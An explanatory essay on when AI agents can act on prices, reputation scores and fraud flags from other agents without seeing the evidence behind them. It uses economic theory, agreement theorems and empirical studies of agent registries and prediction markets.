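# Should AI agents act on prices, scores and flags from other agents without knowing the reasons?

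## What a compressed signal is and what it leaves out

AI agents are programs, most of which now run on large language models, that work towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out through other software and checking the result. They increasingly deal with one another, often through very short messages such as a price, a rating or a warning. The receiving agent does not see the evidence behind the message. Sometimes it should act on the message anyway, and sometimes it should find out more first. Economists worked on how to tell these situations apart for people and firms long before there were AI agents.

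Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs 500 pumps and is considering one supplier. The supplier's pricing agent quotes $180 a pump, a reputation service's agent gives the supplier a score of 0.97 based on earlier buyers' reports, and a payment company's screening agent flags the supplier for possible fraud. The purchasing agent must decide whether to place the $90,000 order without knowing the supplier's costs, what the buyers reported or what pattern set off the flag.

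### Signals, reasons and provenance

A compressed signal is a short message (a price, score, count, verdict or flag) that summarises information without including it.

The reasons for a signal are the evidence and inference that led the sender to it. For example, the screening agent may have found that the supplier's bank account had appeared in an earlier fraud case, and inferred that the same people were behind both. A language model asked why it flagged a supplier will write a fluent justification, but a justification written afterwards gives the reasons only if it reports what actually led to the flag.

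Provenance is the record of which sources a signal rests on. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines it more broadly, as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Provenance can be useful even when the reasons stay hidden. A list of the forty buyers behind the 0.97 would let the purchasing agent notice that one owner controls thirty of them, without revealing what any of them wrote.

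Deferring means acting on another agent's signal without examining the reasons for it. The purchasing agent could defer to the score and order all 500 pumps, or defer to the flag and order none. It could also give a signal less weight, for example by ordering 50 pumps first or holding back payment until they arrive. Or it could ask for reasons, which takes time and may cost money. The payment company might refuse to answer, and somebody would have to check any answer it gave.

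### Two suppliers with the same score

Suppose a reputation score is the share of orders that went well (real services often use more complex formulas). Two suppliers, A and B, have each received 98 small orders worth $100 and two large ones worth $50,000. Each has failed twice. A's failures were random and happened to be on small orders, while B failed on both of its large ones.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
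|---|---|---|
| Reputation score | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Small orders that went well | 96 of 98 | 98 of 98 |
| Large orders that went well | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Share of total order value delivered | 99.8% | 8.9% |

If B's two failures had fallen at random among its 100 orders, the chance of their hitting exactly the two large ones would be 1 in 4,950, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Suppose a buyer has another large order to place. A's failures had nothing to do with size, so 98% is a fair estimate of its chance of success on this order or any other. If the buyer began by treating every success rate for B on large orders as equally likely, then after two failures in two attempts it would put B's chance of success on the next one at 25%.

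A buyer with a $100 order can ignore all this, because either supplier will do, and B's record on small orders is if anything slightly better. How much information a score leaves out therefore matters less than whether that information is relevant to the decision. Two scores, one for small orders and one for large, would distinguish A from B completely without the full order history, and they would still be compressed signals.

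*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, identifies this weakness in buyers that turn a global reputation score directly into a payment decision. Such a buyer may risk any amount, because the reputation mechanism sets no limit. In the example, the buyer would approve a $90,000 purchase as readily as a $100 one on the basis of B's 98 small orders.

A record can also omit the cause of a failure. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat the level of detail in records of agents' past behaviour as an open design question, and ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted. A count of broken contracts doesn't distinguish accidental breaches from habitual ones. Prices and flags omit causes too. A price of $180 could reflect surplus stock or cheap bearings, and a fraud flag could come from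 a stolen identity or a mistyped address.

### How far a signal should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

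Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates this with a medical test, and the same numbers work for a fraud flag. Suppose one in five suppliers is fraudulent, so the prior odds of fraud are 1:4. The screening agent flags 90% of fraudulent suppliers and 30% of honest ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The flag has more than doubled the probability of fraud from 20%, but the supplier is still more likely honest than not.

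Giving a signal less weight here means using a likelihood ratio closer to 1. A purchasing agent that doubted the screening agent's figures might use 1.5 instead of 3, which would make the posterior odds 1.5:4, or a probability of about 27%. Using a ratio of exactly 1 is the same as ignoring the flag, because it leaves the odds unchanged.

The flag includes none of the numbers used in this calculation, so the purchasing agent has to get the prior odds and the screening agent's error rates from somewhere else or guess them.

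The calculation also assumes that the screening agent reports what it finds, but an agent with something to gain might not. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with this problem, studies rules that produce good outcomes when participants hold private information and pursue their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz began the field, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it further. According to the Nobel Prize press release on their work, it has helped economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures.

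### Where AI agents meet such signals

The purchasing agent is close to current practice. The trade press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, July 2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, though companies were still working out how much authority to give them. Marketplaces for agents combine several compressed signals. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes one whose search function ranks agents by reputation, price, availability and how well their capabilities match the request.

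The largest public body of evidence comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries where agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains can look each other up and leave feedback. In the original draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025, *ERC-8004*), a piece of feedback could hold a rating such as 95, with optional fields for proof of payment and supporting data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the version that went live in January 2026. It covers all registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May, with more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 feedback records.

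In that version, the blockchain stores a score and two free-form tags describing what it measures. Any further detail goes in an optional file stored elsewhere, where a reviewer can name the task and attach proof of payment. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of the feedback records had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task, so a buyer looking for the reasons behind a score would usually have found none there.

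Payment systems use an even sparser format. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* specifies how software can pay with a customer's card within set limits on amount, time and merchant. Every request must include at least one risk signal with a type, a whole-number score and a recommended action: block the payment, send it for manual review or authorise it. The specification's examples pair scores of 5 and 10 with authorisation and a score of 15 with manual review. The risk signal has no field for the evidence. It closely resembles the flag in the running example, except that it concerns the buyer's card rather than the supplier.

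Automated trading is the oldest case, since trading programs acted on prices alone well before language models existed. AI agents are now starting to trade too, or at least advertising that they will. Xiong and colleagues found that 67% of registered agents with usable descriptions offered trading or related financial services, though most of these descriptions came from two templates.

Between 3% and 15% of the agents registered on each blockchain had both a valid registration file and a declared service, and most of the rest were placeholders, so the registration counts overstate the number of working agents. Larger organisations also seem to be moving slowly. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. They found that few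 organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents, though many run several agents separately. However, customers' own agents are starting to use companies' services, so a firm may have to deal with outside agents whether or not it planned to.

### The case for acting without reasons

Acting on a bare signal can look careless, but there is a serious argument for it. It has five premises:

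1. **The signal contains everything in the reasons that bears on this decision.** A signal like this is sufficient: learning the reasons as well would not change the receiver's best action. A score of 0.98 comes close to being sufficient for a $100 order from supplier A or B, since the buyer would go ahead with either after reading the full history.

2. **It rests on evidence the receiver has not already counted.** Suppose a second screening agent, with the same error rates as the first, also flags the pump supplier. If its errors are independent of the first agent's, the purchasing agent should multiply by 3 again, and the odds of fraud go from 3:4 to 9:4, or about 69%. If the second agent merely copied the first flag, the odds should stay at 3:4. The message looks the same in both cases.

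3. **Reactions to the signal do not distort it.** Other buyers can see the flag too. If they cancel their orders, the supplier may run short of cash and start delivering late, and the late deliveries may bring further flags. The later flags would then partly reflect what buyers did about the first one.

4. **Its source had cause to be accurate.** A reputation service that loses customers whenever its scores mislead them has such a cause. One that takes its fees from the suppliers it rates may have cause to be generous.

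5. **Getting and checking the reasons would cost more than it would save.** The saving here is the value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting at once. A day spent on the buyers' reports could easily be worth it for $90,000 of pumps and would be absurd for a $100 order. De Rossi and colleagues built a similar idea into their draft, which offers several ways of establishing trust and matches the level of security to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis.

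If all five hold, the purchasing agent should act on the signal as it stands. It would use the information correctly, and asking for more would be a waste.

The premises overlap a little, because premise 5 adds nothing when a signal really is sufficient. Checking the reasons is then wasteful, however little effort it takes. Premise 5 matters when a signal falls somewhat short of sufficient and either the reasons might change the decision but probably won't, or a wrong decision would do little harm.

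When a premise fails, asking for reasons is not always the right response. If two flags share a source, the purchasing agent can count them once, and it only needs to know where they came from to do that. If the supplier's friends wrote the reports behind the 0.97, reading those reports may make the purchasing agent more confident without informing it any better. It would do better to give the score less weight or look for a buyer with no ties to the supplier.

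## When a price is enough to act on

Premise 1, that the signal is sufficient for the decision, is most likely to be true when the signal is a price. Economists have argued for eighty years that buyers can do the right thing knowing a price and almost nothing else, and they have proved versions of this claim. But the proofs rely on conditions that some of the things AI agents might want to buy don't meet.

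### Hayek's tin example

The classic argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which opposed central planning. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know about one idle machine or one half-empty ship, and that no planner could collect it all in time. But these people know little about the rest of the economy, so they need information about it in a form they can use.

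In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a source of supply has gone or because somebody has found a new use for it. He holds that tin users don't need to know which happened. They only need to know that some of the tin they used to consume is now worth more elsewhere, and they can learn that from a higher price alone.

Suppose a can maker could use up to four tonnes of tin a month. The first tonne is worth $50,000 to it, the second $42,000, the third $34,000 and the fourth $26,000. At a price of $30,000 a tonne, it buys three. If the price rises to $36,000, it cuts back to two, because a third tonne would now cost $2,000 more than it is worth. Two tonnes is the right amount whether the price rose because a mine closed or because an electronics firm found a new use for tin.

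The can maker has to decide only how much tin to buy now. For the benefit of tin users as a whole, it should get a tonne only if that tonne is worth more to it than to whoever would otherwise get it. It knows what the tonne is worth to itself, and in a competitive market the price is a good measure of what it is worth to others, because anyone who valued it at more than the price would try to buy it and push the price up. A closed mine or a new use for tin can affect this comparison only by changing what others would give for tin, so a can maker that knows the price doesn't also need to know the cause.

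Hayek grants that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices work less well as they become more rigid. But he claims that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction" while hardly any of them know why. He also assumes that a few people do know. They hear of the new demand directly and switch tin to it, and their purchases move the price. Everyone else can respond to the price without knowing the reasons because these buyers have already acted on them.

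### An exact definition of a sufficient signal

Write s for the signal, r for the reasons behind it and u(a) for the receiver's payoff from action a. The signal is sufficient for a decision if there is one action, a*, that does at least as well as any other whatever the reasons turn out to be:

E[u(a*) | s, r] ≥ E[u(a) | s, r], for every available action a and every r that could lie behind s

Here E[…] is the expected payoff given what follows the bar and anything the receiver already knew. The action a* must be the same for every r. For the can maker, a* is "buy two tonnes" whether r is "a mine closed" or "there is a new use".

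Statisticians use "sufficient" more strictly. They call a number sufficient only if, once it is known, the rest of the data would add nothing about the quantity of interest. The price of tin usually fails that test as a guide to the tin industry, because someone who learned that a mine had closed would know much more than they could from the price alone. But the can maker would still place the same order. This weaker kind of sufficiency depends on the decision, so the same price can be sufficient for one buyer and not for another.

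### Prices as the shortest message

Segal (2006) points out in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* that Hayek compared prices only with central planning. This comparison left open whether some other kind of message could do the same job more briefly. Leonid Hurwicz took up this question in the 1970s, as did Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter.

Suppose somebody announces a proposed set of trades together with prices. Each participant checks only whether its own trade is the best it can afford at those prices. If everyone accepts, the proposal is efficient: no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. According to *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006), Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter showed that, under certain conditions, no other mechanism can verify efficiency with a shorter message.

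*Comparing finite mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Marschak, 2003) describes the message as including the trades as well as the prices. With 100 traders and ten goods, the message contains 900 numbers: nine prices, each measured against the tenth good, and nine trades for each of 99 traders. The remaining trades follow from the traders' budgets and the requirement that purchases match sales. A full account of even one trader's preferences would be far longer, because it would need a value for every possible combination of quantities.

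The result has several conditions:

- **Convexity.** Roughly, goods come in any quantity, and people prefer a mixture of goods to an extreme amount of one.
- **No smuggling.** The theorem measures length by counting numbers, so it has to exclude tricks that pack two numbers into one, such as writing 0.27 and 0.81 as 0.2871. Mount and Reiter excluded them by requiring messages to vary smoothly with circumstances. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, found that their result is true under some definitions of informational efficiency and false under others, though it does hold under the one he considered best.
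- **Checking rather than finding.** The theorem covers the message that confirms a good allocation once somebody has proposed it. Finding the right prices can take many more rounds.
- **Honest participants.** According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), much of the early work studied the costs of information and computation and left incentives aside. When participants pursue their own interests, the mechanism generally needs a larger set of messages, as Reiter and Reichelstein (1988) showed in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*.

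Nisan and Segal dropped the first two conditions. They allowed indivisible goods and any preferences, and measured success by the total value to the participants, assuming that money can compensate anyone who loses out. They proved that any communication that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if nobody mentions a price.

Suppose a translation agent and a search agent both want the same computing slot, and their messages show that it is worth at least 6 to the translation agent and at most 4 to the search agent. The translation agent should get the slot, and any price between 4 and 6 would produce that outcome. Suppose instead the messages showed only that the slot was worth at least 5 to the translation agent and at most 7 to the search agent. Then there would be no price that one agent would certainly pay and the other certainly would not. But the messages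 wouldn't have settled who should get the slot either, because the true values could be 5 and 7.

The general proof works the same way. For each alternative allocation, it adds up the most that each agent could gain from switching to it, given the messages so far. If the total is more than zero, the alternative might be better, so the messages haven't established that the proposed allocation is best. If the total is never more than zero for any alternative, these maximum gains can serve as the prices. The proof doesn't assume that agents are selfish, so prices would be useful even among perfectly cooperative AI agents.

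But the theorem supports Hayek less than it may seem to. Its "prices" may differ for every agent and every combination of goods, so conveying them can take far more than the single number that Hayek's tin users see.

It also applies only when the outcome must be guaranteed to be the best one. Segal gives an example in which prices are unnecessary if a very high probability is good enough. Two agents must choose one of a million options, and each independently likes each option with a probability of 1 in 30,000. Each will almost certainly like some of them, but the chance that they both like the same one is only about 0.1%. So letting one agent choose gives the best possible result about 99.9% of the time, and naming the choice takes 20 bits. Segal suggests this may be part of why firms rely on managers' authority instead of internal prices for many decisions.

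### Goods that are worth more together

Suppose two identical computing slots are available. Agent A has a job that needs both, so the pair is worth 3 to it and a single slot is worth nothing. Agent B needs only one slot, which is worth 2 to it. The best allocation gives both slots to A, for a total value of 3 instead of 2.

No price per slot will lead A to buy both slots and B to buy none. To keep B from buying, each slot must cost at least 2, so the pair must cost at least 4, but A will pay at most 3 for the pair. At 1.50 a slot, A wants both and B wants one, so the agents ask for three slots when there are only two. At 2.10, neither agent wants any.

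Acting on the price alone could also hurt A. If the slots sell one after the other and A buys the first for 1.40, B may then bid up to 2 for the second. A would then have to pay more than 2 to win it, for a total above 3.40, or keep a slot it can't use. Before buying the first slot, A needs to know who else wants the second and how much they would pay, and it can't learn that from the price of the first.

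Prices for combinations solve the problem. If A can buy the pair for 2.50 or a single slot for 0.50, while B must pay 2 whether it buys one slot or both, A takes the pair and B has no reason to buy. Splitting the slots would also bring the seller 2.50, so the seller has no reason to prefer it. But there are now four prices for two slots, and A and B face different ones. With 30 different items there are more than a billion combinations, and Nisan and Segal proved that in general an efficient protocol must communicate a price for every combination to at least one agent.

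One price per item is enough when goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a buyer want less of another. Nisan and Segal call this condition very restrictive. A doesn't meet it, because a higher price for one slot can make A give up both. They also found that exact efficiency still requires an enormous amount of communication under a slightly weaker condition, where each extra item adds no more value than the one before.

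Agents can do better when the items are identical, as these two slots are, because each can report roughly what one slot, two slots and so on would be worth to it. A would report 0 and 3, B would report 2 and 2, and whoever runs the allocation would give A both. Nisan and Segal showed that rounded reports like these can bring the total value within any chosen percentage of the best possible, with messages that grow only with the logarithm of the number of items. The reports are also compressed signals, but here they lead to the best allocation, which a price per slot can't do.

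### Buying to use and buying to resell

The can maker knew what tin was worth to it, but a trader who buys tin to resell depends on the later price. Suppose a trader sees the same price of $36,000 a tonne and considers buying ten tonnes to sell in six months. If the price rose because of a strike at a mine, it may fall back to $30,000 once the strike ends, and the trader would lose $60,000. If it rose because of a new use that is still spreading, it may reach $42,000, and the trader would gain $60,000. The trader should buy only in the second case, so the price alone isn't enough to decide.

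Segal distinguishes agents that know their own preferences from agents whose preferences depend on what others know. His two examples of the second kind are resale and a good whose quality somebody else knows better. The purchasing agent can be either kind when it buys pumps. If it has used the same model for years, the $180 price is all it needs to know about the supplier's costs. If it has never seen the pump before, it has to consider whether the price is low because of surplus stock or cheap bearings.

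A buyer can start speculating without noticing. A can maker that fills its warehouse because tin "looks cheap" is guessing at next year's price, whatever it plans to do with the tin. It then has the same reasons as a trader to ask about the strike.

### Costs that nobody is charged for

A price may also be enough for a buyer that cares only about its own profit but mislead one that cares about anything else. Suppose smelting a tonne of tin does $8,000 of damage to a river and the smelter pays none of it. At a price of $30,000, the can maker buys its third tonne, worth $34,000, and gains $4,000. With the damage to the river included, the tonne cost $38,000, so everyone together is $4,000 worse off.

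The can maker doesn't need the smelter's full records to avoid this. If it had to pay the $8,000 as a tax, its price would be $38,000 and it would buy two tonnes. Nisan and Segal note that other economists extended the early efficiency results to public goods and effects on third parties. Public goods generally require personalised prices, because people value the same public good differently.

### How much of what traders know gets into a price

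The tin trader can also ignore causes, but only to the extent that prices reflect what traders know. If enough traders had known that the strike would soon end, they would have sold their stocks, and the price would never have reached $36,000.

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, measured how much of traders' information prices reflected in laboratory markets, where they could observe exactly how much information the traders held. According to Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, they used 664 markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all of the information that every trader had, but less than half of the traders' private information. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, report experiments in which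 prices had no correlation with what the assets were worth. Those prices were not especially volatile, so a price can be stable without being informed. Galanis's own experiments, in which AI agents traded on private signals, also had mixed results.

In theory, a price can even reveal nothing of what the traders know. Segal describes two traders who each see the toss of a different coin. They can trade a security that pays 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Whatever a trader's own coin shows, the chance of a match is one half, so both are willing to trade at 0.50 and neither learns anything from the price. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the security's value.

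There is also reason to expect some gap in any market where information is costly. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in 1980, and a paper quoted in Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments* applies their argument to laboratory markets. Suppose it costs $5,000 to find out when the strike will end. If the price immediately reflected whatever anyone discovered, a trader who paid the $5,000 could not profit from the answer and would do worse than one who just watched the price. Nobody would pay, so the price would have nothing to reflect, and finding out would become profitable again. A market can settle only where prices reveal part of the information and leave informed traders enough profit to cover their costs.

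This limits how many agents can sensibly rely on the price alone when estimating an asset's value. Each one may be right to save the $5,000, but if they all do, the price will no longer be worth relying on. Free public information can have a similar effect. *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory market in which releasing a public signal reduced traders' demand for other information. Prices reflected the public signal too heavily and became less informative overall.

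### What happens when somebody pushes a price

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well prices recover from trades that contain no information. A prediction market lets people bet on whether an event will happen, so its price can be read as a probability. They randomly divided 817 markets on the platform Manifold into thirds. In one third they bet until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bet until it fell by 5, and in the last they did nothing.

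| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Most of these markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. The researchers skipped any market where the move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money, an amount worth $2 in charitable donations. In markets with more traders than the median, a third of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% in the others. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 23% in the rest, though this difference was only weakly significant. A smaller follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars had broadly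 similar results.

The researchers' model offers an explanation that bears directly on deferring. In one version, each trader forms a belief by mixing the market price with its own estimate:

belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × own estimate

When λ is 0, traders don't treat the price as evidence, and they bet against it whenever they disagree with it. In the basic simulation, with 11 such traders, about 40% of the push eventually disappears. When λ is 1, every trader believes the price, so nobody has a reason to trade and all the push remains. More deference to a price therefore makes the price easier to manipulate. The pattern in the Metaculus markets is consistent with this, since traders there had another estimate to consult. But the researchers didn't assign markets to Metaculus at random, so they can't be sure of the cause.

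A push of this size wouldn't matter to most users of the price. After 60 days the average market was about 3 points from where it would have been, and Manifold's prices are well calibrated in general. Events priced near 40% have happened about 40% of the time. But if an agent acts automatically when a probability passes 50%, someone could trigger it for a couple of dollars. It would be wise to check how many people trade in a market before relying on it, or to compare the price with an independent forecast.

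### Auctions for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose using prices to coordinate AI agents. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and high-priority slots for running tasks. The bids would set the prices. The proposal is untested, so the conditions above are the best available guide to where it would work.

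The main aim is fairness, judged by a test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, under which no user should prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. Suppose A and B from the earlier example start with 10 units each, and unspent currency is worth its face value to them. A buys the pair of slots for 2.50 and keeps 7.50, a combination it values at 10.50. B keeps its 10 units. B would value A's position at 9.50, and A would value B's at 10, so neither envies the other. This outcome requires a price for the pair. With one price per slot, there was no price at which A got both slots and B was content to go without.

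Computing power for an agent's own tasks is the most promising case. The agent can often estimate what finishing a task is worth to its user, and it doesn't need to know why other agents are busy. If it can do a little more with each extra hour of computing, a single price per hour may well be enough. If its job is all or nothing, like A's, the auction should let it bid for the whole quantity at once. Hours of computing on the same type of machine are much alike, so short reports of what each quantity is worth to each agent could lead to an allocation close to the best one.

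Bundles of different resources are harder to auction. An agent may need a dataset, a tool to process it and a slot to run the job, and have no use for any two without the third. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the need to account for relationships between resources. The auction could offer a limited menu of packages, which would keep the messages short but might miss the best allocation.

Tomašev and colleagues also mention harm to outsiders, such as the carbon footprint of running agents, which the auction price would include only if somebody added a charge. They accept that equal budgets might not make the contest equal, because more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They also warn of crashes like that of May 2010, in which automated traders reacted to one another's trades.

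A bidding agent should be most reluctant to act on the price alone when it is buying a dataset. The seller usually knows more about the data's quality than the buyer does, and a high price may only mean that other bidders made the same hopeful guess. Before bidding much, the agent would do better to ask for a sample or a record of where the data came from.

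## What is lost when agents share conclusions but not evidence

A can manufacturer can act on the price of tin because it already knows what tin is worth to it. But a probability or a verdict is a claim about the world, and the receiver often has only part of the evidence needed to judge it. Premise 1 holds only if hearing the other agents' conclusions leads to the same action as seeing their evidence would. Sometimes it does, but an agent that sees only the conclusions may be unable to tell when it doesn't.

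### Why honest agents can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann considered two agents who start with the same prior probabilities, see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. He proved that if their current estimates of something are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both agents know the two estimates, both know that both know them, and so on without end. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes common knowledge as the limit of an infinite exchange of information. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the theorem holds even if neither agent has any idea what sort of evidence the other has.

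Aumann's theorem describes the agents' final agreement but not how they reach it. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) models a conversation in which the agents take turns announcing their estimates, and each updates on what the other's announcement implies. If the number of possible situations is finite, they agree after a finite number of rounds.

Suppose a pump has broken down from one of nine equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 9. The warranty covers causes 3 and 4. Agent A's test shows whether the cause is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Agent B's test shows whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. Each agent knows what the other's test can show, but not its result. The actual cause is 1.

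1. A knows the cause is 1, 2 or 3. The warranty covers one of the three, so A says 1/3.
2. B knows the cause is 1, 2, 3 or 4. A would have said 1/3 in any of these cases, so B learns nothing and says 1/2.
3. B would have said 1/2 for cause 1, 2 or 3, so A learns nothing either and says 1/3 again.
4. This time B does learn something. If the cause had been 4, A would have started with 4, 5 and 6, and B's answer of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6. A would then have said 1. So B rules out cause 4 and says 1/3.

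They now agree on 1/3, the same estimate they would have reached by comparing test results. B changed its estimate after hearing the same number twice. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two agents can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before they agree.

### How many messages agreement takes

A conversation that ends eventually might still take too long to be useful. Aaronson asked how many messages two agents need before their estimates are within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and proved that this is always enough:

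number of messages = 1/(δε²)

The agents need at most 1,000 messages to bring their estimates within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, and this limit doesn't depend on how much they know.

The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate, taken over everything the agents might have seen. An agent with no evidence always gives the same middling number. Evidence spreads its estimates out towards 0 and 1, which raises the average square. Suppose A announces an estimate a, and B updates to b. Then

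E[b²] − E[a²] = E[(b − a)²]

As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so disagreement this large must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

Aaronson also showed that each message can be just "high", "medium" or "low", describing the agent's estimate relative to that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation. The number of messages needed still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), though the constant in the proof is much larger.

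Real agents may not share a prior or be able to work out what every announcement implies about the other's evidence, and the theory requires both. Aaronson designed a version for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and Aaronson accepts that it isn't practical. The theory also describes very unusual conversations. If Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice replies with 90%, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

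The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree on a good estimate, which matters more here. Two agents that ignored all their evidence and both reported 1/2, for example, would agree immediately.

### Two coins

Even agents that use their evidence perfectly can agree on a useless estimate. Segal's two traders each saw one fair coin and could bet on whether the coins matched. If they announced probabilities instead of trading, both would say 0.5 whatever they had seen, and repeating their estimates would never change anything. One bit from each ("heads" or "tails") would settle the question.

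Something similar could happen with the pump supplier. Suppose one screening agent has the country where the supplier is registered, another has the country of its bank account, and the sign of fraud is that the two differ. If neither country is suspicious in itself, both agents will report ordinary risk. The purchasing agent would miss the mismatch whether it averaged the two reports or took the higher one.

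Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that agents who share only their estimates could agree on a different estimate from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. But they found that this is rare. In their setting, the agents reach the same estimate as they would by sharing evidence, in a single step, with probability 1.

The reason is roughly that an exact number can identify the evidence behind it. Suppose both coins land heads 51% of the time. An agent that sees heads now reports 0.51, and one that sees tails reports 0.49, so each can work out what the other saw. This works only if the agents know the exact bias and report enough decimal places. If they round to the nearest 10%, both report 0.5 again. The result is therefore of little use to an agent that receives "low risk" or a yes-or-no flag.

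### Evidence that overlaps and evidence that combines

The coins are an extreme case of informational complements, where each piece of evidence is worth more once the other is known, whereas informational substitutes are worth less. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives medical tests as an example. One test may be more likely to give a false positive when another does, so treating them as independent would move the estimate too far. Two other tests may detect different subtypes of the disease and so complement each other. A patient who knew how all the tests were related could combine the results correctly, but the results don't include that information.

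One way to measure the value of evidence is how much it reduces the average squared error of an estimate. The table shows this reduction for a yes-or-no question when the estimated probability of "yes" starts at 50%.

| Evidence | Error with neither piece | Error with one | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent tests, each right 80% of the time | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One such test and a copy of its result | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
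| Two coins, when the question is whether they match | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second independent test adds about half as much value as the first, and a copy adds none, so shared sources matter a lot when agents count verdicts. In the coin example, all the value comes from the second piece of information.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that agents with substitutable evidence can't end up like the two coin watchers. Write a and b for the agents' estimates and p for the estimate they would make with all the evidence. If their evidence meets a strict version of the substitutes condition, then

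if ¼E[(a − b)²] ≤ ε, then E[(p − a)²] ≤ 10ε^(1/3)

and the same holds for b. So agents that come close enough to agreement, by any route, must also be close to the right estimate. They will also stay close to agreement from then on, whereas in general two agents can nearly agree for many rounds and then sharply disagree.

"Agreement" here means being close on average over all the evidence the agents might have seen, so saying the same number once is not enough. If both of the 80% tests come back positive, both agents start at 0.8, but each should move to 0.94 on hearing the other. An agent is therefore wrong to conclude that it has nothing to learn from hearing its own estimate repeated.

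The guarantee is loose, because the formula requires a typical gap between the agents of about 0.00006 to ensure a typical error of at most 0.1. Frongillo and colleagues also found a much better method for the same kind of evidence. Each agent sends its first estimate once, rounded to the nearest 0.01, and the other updates on it. The typical error is then at most 0.01. So when evidence is substitutable, one short number from each agent can replace nearly all the reasons, provided the receiver knows how the sender's numbers relate to the evidence.

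### How restrictive the condition is

Frongillo and colleagues call their condition "quite strong". The evidence has to be substitutable at the start and also for every combination, however narrow, of what the two agents might each have seen, because everything an agent says narrows down what it might have seen.

In one example, two agents see the same coin flip, and each also gets a card marked 0 or 1. The cards match 90% of the time if the coin lands heads and differ 90% of the time if it lands tails. Each agent estimates the probability that the cards differ, and both say 10% after heads or 90% after tails. Their estimates agree immediately, but they would know for certain whether the cards differ if they compared them.

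Once both agents know how the coin landed, one card doesn't reduce the error without the other. The evidence can still look substitutable, because what the first agent sees reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, while adding what the second sees removes only the remaining 0.09. Most of the first reduction comes from the coin, which both agents can see. Similarly, two screening agents could both know that a supplier is in a risky industry, agree on a high risk, and never discover what their separate records would show in combination.

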